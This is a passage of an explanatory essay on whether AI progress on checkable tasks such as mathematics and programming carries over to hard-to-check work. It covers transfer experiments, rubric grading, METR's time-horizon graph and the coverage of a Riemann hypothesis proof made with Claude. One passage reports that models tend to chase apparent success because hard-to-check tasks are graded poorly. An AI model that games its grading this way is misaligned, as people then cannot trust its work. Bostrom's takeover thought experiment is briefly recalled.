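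Gains also carried over in the opposite direction, and more completely. Training on chat requests, which have no correct answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Most of that improvement appeared with only 1,000 requests. The training was therefore probably bringing out abilities the model already had, much as random rewards did for some earlier Qwen models. None of the eight main training runs used a random reward for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 37.7-point gain came from getting better at mathematics. Some of it may have come from a raw model learning to give complete, orderly answers.

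The scores also depend on which model judges the answers, which is another reason for caution. Yin and colleagues rescored three of the trained models with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The mathematics model's Arena-Hard score fell from 64.2 to 32.8 and the chat model's from 79.4 to 40.5. The chat model still scored higher, but its lead roughly halved. The untrained model was not rescored, so the evidence for the rise from 26.5 to 64.2 comes entirely from the original judge, Qwen2-72B, which may favour the style of a related model. A model judge can also assess whether an answer is clear and plausible, but it cannot test whether the advice works.

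The result may not hold for the models that companies sell, which are far larger and have already had extensive chat training. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size, training on mathematics produced 59 percent of the Arena-Hard gain that chat training did, down from 71 percent with the smaller model. They tested only single replies, not long projects in which an agent makes many successive decisions.

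### Weak and negative transfer

Other experiments found that improvement in mathematics can leave a model no better elsewhere, or worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The training method made a large difference. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to imitate worked solutions, its average on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, fell from 45.7 to 21.1. When they used reinforcement learning on the same problems instead, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2.

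To compare models, they divided each model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, the ratio with reinforcement learning was 29 percent. But nearly nine-tenths of that came from CoQA, a test of questions about a passage of text, on which the model had started with a score of only 10. Without CoQA, the ratio would be about 5 percent. The score for following instructions rose by less than a point.

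Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Some of their results, before and after training, were:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
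| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

After identical training, one of the two models improved at planning, common sense and tool use, while the other got worse. Predicting whether either model's other abilities would improve from its mathematics score would therefore have been hard.

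Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training makes the strategies that solved the mathematics problems more common. For a new task, let S be the strategies that training favours and M the strategies that work. In an idealised version of their model, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

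where π₀ is how often the original model would have picked the strategies in question. Suppose it used strategies A, B and C on 50, 30 and 20 percent of attempts, and training favours A and B. If only B works on the new task, success rises from 30 percent to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. If only C works, success falls from 20 percent to zero.

Their data fit this explanation reasonably well. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in a set of attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. If the explanation is right, mathematical training will help with other tasks to the extent that those tasks reward the same ways of thinking, which planning a delivery route probably does and calming an angry customer may not.

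Gains carry over more consistently between similar checkable tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the training tasks were collected. On one set of 20 projects lasting several hours, longer than anything in its training, it completed five, up from one. This is good evidence that such training teaches a model more than how to pass one particular test, but it only shows transfer from some programming tasks to others.

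### Extending the checks

Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can reward hard-to-check work directly. One approach is to have a model write new automatic checks. In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote 418 puzzle generators, each with a program to check the answers. Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 9.8 to 14.0, although the training set contained no real mathematics problems. For the same total number of puzzles, training on more kinds worked better. However, the researchers had to leave out topics that a program could not check, so this method only produces more checkable tasks.

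A rubric can make more tasks checkable. Ball (2025) argues in *CAPE* that many qualities seem subjective only because nobody has specified the context. He divides good customer service at a particular company into four requirements. Suppose a customer complains angrily that a birthday present hasn't arrived. Reply A apologises, offers to pass the complaint to a supervisor, promises nothing, and closes by asking whether the customer is satisfied. Reply B explains that the parcel went to an old address and that a replacement, sent after a stock check, will arrive on Thursday.

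| Requirement | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the problem before offering solutions | Yes | No |
| Offers to involve someone senior if the customer is frustrated | Yes | No |
| Promises no date without checking availability | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether the customer is satisfied before closing | Yes | No |
| Score | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Most customers would prefer reply B, but training on this rubric would make replies like A more common. Adding "solves the problem" as a fifth requirement would help, but somebody would then have to judge whether the reply solves it, or wait until Thursday to find out.

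Ball supports his argument with a study in which five people assessed 500 answers. When they judged whether medical advice was good, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they judged whether it recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged known dangers, agreement rose to 0.73. It reached 0.98 when they ran a program and reported its result, but that mostly shows that people can read a program's output. The rise to 0.73 is more interesting, but the five were also answering a different question, and advice can stay within the approved list and still be bad.

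Another option is to have a model grade an answer by comparing it with one written by an expert. The model can accept differences in wording that a simple program would reject. Ball cites research by Su and colleagues in which only 60 percent of mathematics problems, and 45 percent of questions from a wider range of fields, had answers simple enough for fixed rules to check. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extends reference-based rewards to open-ended writing. The danger is that the model being trained learns to resemble the reference. A good essay with a different argument could score lower than a mediocre one that covers the expected points.

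Model judges and reward models need neither a rubric nor a reference, so they can grade almost anything, but they also reward work that only looks good. A judge is more useful if it has to name a specific fault, because a person can often confirm the fault quickly. Confirming that there are no faults is much harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current models' tendency to pursue apparent success mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. If so, carelessly extending rewards to such tasks could make models seem better at them while making their work less trustworthy.

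Developers can also split a task into parts and check each part separately. For a market report, a program could confirm that the figures match their sources and the totals add up. But a report can pass every one of these checks and still not answer the client's question, because that depends on the report as a whole.

### Can a hard-to-check task become checkable?

Splitting a task into parts can also reveal progress that a single verdict would not show. An AI safety researcher demonstrated this by having 12 models, released over about three years, reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the experiment, one program argues for the correct digit in an image and another argues for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. To reproduce this, a model had to train the judge and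 build the game between the debaters.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 could define the image classifier but got other essential parts wrong. One of o1's attempts was the first to contain a genuine debate. Programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but under pass-or-fail grading the ability seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5, because almost every earlier attempt failed.

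Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If a model meets each of 14 requirements with probability q, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability q¹⁴:

| Average requirements met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 7 (q = 0.5) | 0.006% |
| 11.2 (q = 0.8) | 4% |
| 12.6 (q = 0.9) | 23% |
| 13.3 (q = 0.95) | 49% |

Going from 7 requirements to 11 is a large improvement that someone looking only for finished work would hardly notice.

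The researcher also concludes, more boldly, that a task can seem hard to check partly because current models are bad at it. In 2023, reproducing this experiment would have seemed unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because models' attempts were so bad that checking them would have revealed almost no differences. Once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

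That is convincing for this task, but the task was unusually favourable. The experiment was already published, so someone who knew what a correct version looked like could write the list of requirements. Nobody can do that for a discovery that hasn't happened yet. Partial scores can also mislead. In one faulty program, a missing minus sign made the debater that was supposed to lie help instead. A program with only that fault could meet most of the requirements and still produce useless results.

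Tasks can be hard to check for at least two reasons. Some lack a good scoring method, a problem that is likely to disappear as models and rubrics improve. Others require experiments or years of observation, which better models won't eliminate. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, distinguishes being easy to check from having a definite answer. Whether a particular chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment. Better simulations might reduce the number of experiments, but a ten-year effect on patients or pupils will still take ten years to observe.

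### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The most direct test would give matched pairs of tasks to several generations of models. Both tasks in a pair should come from the same field, take a skilled person equally long and be equally new to the models, but only one should be automatically checkable. For example, one task might be to calculate what a company owes under a contract and the other to advise whether it should sign. Experts should grade both without knowing which model did the work, so that a difference in graders can't cause a difference in results.

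If checkable and hard-to-check tasks improved at the same rate, that would favour the early-sign view, even if the hard-to-check tasks started far behind. A lasting difference in rates would favour the special-case view. For example, if time horizons doubled every four months on checkable tasks and every eight months on the others, the ratio between them would grow eightfold in two years. Pass-or-fail grades would measure this poorly because they could hide steady progress.

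METR's study of software maintainers comes close to such a test, but its estimates were too uncertain to show whether the two rates of improvement differ. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but did not establish that they are improving as fast as on checkable ones.

Even if models improved equally fast on checkable and hard-to-check tasks, this wouldn't show that the gains carry over, because developers now also use rubrics and reward models to train directly on hard-to-check work. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run an experiment like that of Yin and colleagues on a leading model. They would train one copy only on checkable tasks, another on open-ended tasks as well, and a third with useless rewards. Experts would then have to grade long pieces of work from all three. Few organisations besides the leading laboratories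 could afford the training, and outsiders usually don't know which tasks a released model was trained on.

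## How do these announcements shape what people believe about AI?

Within three days, Levent Alpöge's statement about a proof in number theory had become a news story about superintelligence. Many people similarly read METR's time horizon as a measure of all work, although it measures mostly software tasks. Others make the opposite mistake and conclude that a proof or a graph of programming tasks has nothing to do with what AI could do for them.

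### From "working with Claude" to "AI solves"

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had found a new result related to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself" and had found the result as a by-product of the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* still had to explain that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Anthropic's post was accurate on this point, so the mistaken belief that Claude had solved the problem probably arose as the news spread.

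On 20 November Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis." The first coverage kept his caution and credited both him and Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that other experts still had to verify the discovery. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that someone would have to check whether the theorem proved in Lean really was the Riemann hypothesis.

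A day later, Romero (2026) published *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, which named Alpöge in the text but not in the title. On 22 November, The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used "AI Solves" in its headline but AI "helps crack" in its summary. Euronews published *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) on 23 November, with a summary reporting that some people wondered if this was "the beginning of advanced super intelligence". The outlet's French edition credited Claude with helping to solve the problem, while its Spanish edition credited Claude with solving it.

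Headline writers had good reason to become more certain, because several proof checkers had accepted the proof by then. But they also stopped mentioning Alpöge, though nobody had discovered anything new about his share of the work.

Alpöge's share of the work seems to have been large. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, complains that many people on social media thought AI had solved the problem alone. He writes that Alpöge guided the work extensively for months, and he also argues that current AI could not have done it without Alpöge. That may be true, but it is a guess, since Claude would have to attempt the proof without an expert to test it. It is accurate to say that a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, whichever of them contributed more.

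The broader claims came from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, as well as from journalists. In his statement he claimed the proof cautiously, but he also described what he had seen as "one dawn across science of something far greater", already extending the result from number theory to all of science.

The Riemann hypothesis also had a special reputation among people who worry about AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI agent that has to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Readers who knew the story were likely to associate the proof with the dangers of AI.

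People can also inflate numbers when they repeat them. Williams describes OpenAI's October release as 706 significant results. That is close to the number of papers, but OpenAI counted only about 234 problems as fully solved.

### General ability, or a party trick?

The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky drew one of the most alarming inferences from the proof. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent. That uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but it suggests that the company could get there.

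Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the headlines about superintelligence. He expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which worries him because that includes making better AI. He does not infer that Claude can now run a hospital. His reasoning is close to Wei's verifier's law. But a reliable score isn't always enough for AI to succeed, as Epoch AI found when it had models try to invent a training method. Alpöge may have used a stronger model, so Epoch AI's result doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim.

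Yudkowsky also points out that earlier results might have come from famous problems that happened to suit AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the suspicion that companies choose their targets after the fact, but it doesn't show how many other problems of similar difficulty Claude has failed to solve.

Marcus gives a more practical reason not to generalise. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that a large community had built over several years. Medicine has nothing comparable, so a hospital that bought the same model would lack much of what made the proof possible.

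It is also a mistake to dismiss the proof because few people need it. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn: "Solving RH [the Riemann hypothesis] doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Kahn is right that the theorem doesn't help with contracts, but the ability that produced it might, depending on how far the model's gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. The experiments on small models gave mixed results.

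Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, which many people expected to change the world but which led to little else. Both results came in fields with clear rules, but the comparison is partly misleading because Deep Blue could only play chess, while companies already use Claude models to write software and analyse data. Even if Claude learned nothing from the proof that applies to other work, it started with a much wider range of abilities than Deep Blue had.

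Everyday blunders also lead people to dismiss announced breakthroughs. A model that advises someone to walk to a car wash is clearly unreliable, and users have good reason to check its next answer, but it may still be able to find a flaw in a digital signature scheme. People who dismiss the breakthrough because of the blunder are treating AI ability as a single quantity. The same assumption would lead someone to conclude from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI must be good at planning a wedding.

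### How people read METR's graph

METR's graph plots each model's time horizon against its release date, and it has spread far beyond specialists. Marcus noted early on in *The latest AI scaling graph* that it had reached the Financial Times. ErnestScribbler links to a description of it as "the most important chart in the world", and Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

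Faisal (2026) reported METR's November 2026 update under the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The full headline adds that AI "still fails the judgment test", so it is more careful than many. But "human work" is far broader than the tasks METR used, and "can finish" suggests that AI succeeds on more than half of them. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported is about three and a half eight-hour days, which is less than a working week.

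Some people at METR have tried to correct such readings. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson. A later article in the magazine, in November, attributed many of the misreadings to the complexity of METR's measures, according to Newsroom America.

METR (2026) responds to several of these misreadings in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, using Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. One of the original study's main authors wrote the note.

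| Common reading | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 can work alone for nearly five hours | The figure is the human time for the tasks |
| Its horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes | The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| The horizon applies to any kind of work | Horizons differ enormously between fields, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world |
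| People can safely hand over any shorter task | Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time |
| Twice the horizon means twice the automation | Failures may become more complex and take people longer to fix |

High reliability is particularly hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99 percent success would require about 300 very different tasks in every band of task length, more than its whole suite contained in March. So nobody can use the graph to find out which jobs a model could do almost without fail, which is what many employers would most like to know.

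Easy grading can also lead people to overestimate what models can do at work. According to the January note, developers can use any automatically gradable task for training as well as for testing. To avoid overestimating, METR would have to build more realistic graded tasks than the laboratories build for training, but the laboratories have much more money.

Task length isn't always a good guide to difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Expensive jobs presumably take longer, so models should have failed them more often. METR's author could not explain why they didn't.

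### Can the graph be saved?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that warnings are not enough, because the graph's flaws are too serious for it to support any meaningful conclusion. Witkin also blames METR for part of the misunderstanding, since METR's summary describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without limiting it to software. This criticism is fair, because a reader who sees only that description has no reason to suspect that the measure may not apply to a task like making coffee.

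Witkin objects mainly to the measurements of how long people took to complete the tasks. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the graph's useful range, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It found the participants mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Since only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, he argues that most participants had a financial reason to work slowly.

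Many of the participants were also unfamiliar with the work. On a set of problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. If a task takes an outsider five hours and an expert one, a model that completes it saves an employer with an expert on staff only one hour of work. METR discloses the difference in speed, but readers who treat the outsiders' times as typical of people in general will still overestimate the model.

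Defenders of the graph often reply that such errors would move every point up or down together and leave the rate of growth unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors may be larger for long tasks than for short ones. The effect could be considerable. The best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Suppose an expert would need the full time for the one-hour tasks but only a fifth of it, or 5.4 hours, for the 27-hour tasks. The doubling time in months would then change from the value on the left to the value on the right:

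$$\frac{20}{\log_2 27}\approx 4.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{20}{\log_2 5.4}\approx 8.2$$

If the errors grow with task length, progress would be about half as fast, though still rapid. It is hard to establish whether they do without better data on how long the tasks take humans. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time hardly changed when the human times varied within plausible limits, which weakens Witkin's case. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, the opposite direction to the errors Witkin describes.

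Witkin adds that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that this should have been the main result. That result would have attracted less attention. But the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the 30 percent figure doesn't show what current models can do.

One reader who replied to Witkin objected that the graph should change people's minds somewhat, and that the useful question is how much. This seems right. The graph is good evidence that models have improved very quickly on well-defined software tasks, but weak evidence about how much of an expert's week they could take over. Results from real workplaces are better evidence of that.

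### Forecasts that depend on time horizons

Forecasters use the graph because few other measures cover so many years on one scale. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The extrapolation depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before, which can't be tested with the graph. If it is, growth speeds up, and one number in the AI Futures Project's model determines by how much. According to METR's January note, changing this number can move the arrival of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050, so any single date quoted from the model mostly reflects the value chosen.

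Simpler forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions too. The same note reaffirmed the original study's projection that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, which assumed a doubling every six to seven months. Horizons would reach that length around September 2027 if they started from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, the newer rate.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, used the measure with suitable caution in a January 2026 forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the best horizon at the time, about five hours, which had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her central estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20 percent chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours, and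 the same chance that it would be above about 40.

By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided her forecast was much too low. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, the test suite had few very long tasks, and the time a human would need for many of those was a guess.

Her first forecast now looks fairly accurate. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her central estimate of 24, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR had added new tasks. An expert had concluded from one surprising model that she was badly wrong, when she may not have been. Readers who know less about the error bars could easily make the same mistake after every announcement.

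### The case against hype

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, object to both the language of these announcements and what people infer from them. In their essay, published in Turkish by Bianet as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (roughly "Don't fall for this summer's AI hype", 2026), they argue that calling software a "superintelligence" or saying that a model has got out of control attributes agency to the product instead of the company that built it. The company benefits because its product sounds superhuman and it has less to answer for when something goes wrong.

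In one small example, Anthropic's August post on prime numbers says Claude "volunteered to write its findings up as a paper", as one might write about a keen graduate student. To its credit, the post also names the employees who examined the work and helped to formalise it. But the phrase "AI solves" leaves out those employees, along with the people who decided what to train the model on and how much computing to use.

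Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" serves as marketing because it groups very different technologies together. A proof that passed Lean's check and a chatbot that gives medical advice may share a brand name. If customers trust the chatbot more because of the proof, the company has benefited from a check that didn't cover the chatbot. Bender also recalls that earlier periods of overpromising ended in AI winters, when people became disillusioned and funding was lost.

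Gebru and Bender could accept every line of the Riemann proof and still object to the word "superintelligence", since their complaint is about who gets the credit and the blame. Critics who treat hype as a reason to doubt the results are mistaken, because Lean's check of a proof does not depend on how its author advertises it.

People who think the public underestimates AI can fairly reply that even specialists have underestimated the speed of progress. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A week before Alpöge announced his proof, according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected one in 2035. One unlikely event doesn't show that these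 predictions were careless, but the dates were many years too late. If specialists can be so wrong, a member of the public who last tried a chatbot in 2024 is probably well behind.

However, these surprises all concern mathematics. Naam finds the reverse on office and research tasks, where popular forecasts gave far longer horizons than OpenAI and Google measured among their own staff. People can therefore underestimate AI in one field while overestimating it in another. Telling them that AI is generally better, or generally worse, than they think would correct one of these errors and reinforce the other.

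### Measuring what people believe

Headlines show only what readers might have learned. Forecasts and share prices are more direct evidence of what people believe, because people commit to a number. Marcus observed that Anthropic's shares had barely moved in after-hours trading since the Riemann announcement, and concluded that investors understood how little the proof would do for business.

Indifference to the proof is only one possible explanation for the flat share price. The announcement came just after the market closed on a Friday, and Marcus was writing that Sunday, so most investors had not yet had a chance to trade normally. Those who could trade may already have been so optimistic about AI that the price reflected an expectation of rapid progress.

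Forecasters and investors also follow AI far more closely than most people, so neither group represents the general public. None of these figures isolates the effect of news about mathematics and coding.

Comparing surveys from before and after an announcement would not isolate the announcement's effect. On the day of the Riemann proof, METR published new time horizons, and Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their Navier–Stokes result. Anyone who changed their mind that weekend could have been reacting to any of these, or to their own experience with a chatbot.

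Researchers could separate the causes with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about the Riemann proof, the office tasks at Epoch AI that models failed, or something unrelated to AI. They could then ask each group how well AI would handle a legal dispute, a school lesson and a programming job. If those who read about the proof were more confident about the legal dispute than those who read about something unrelated, they would be generalising from mathematics. Another group could read the story about the proof with the headline "Mathematician proves Riemann hypothesis with Claude", to test how much depends on the words "AI solves".
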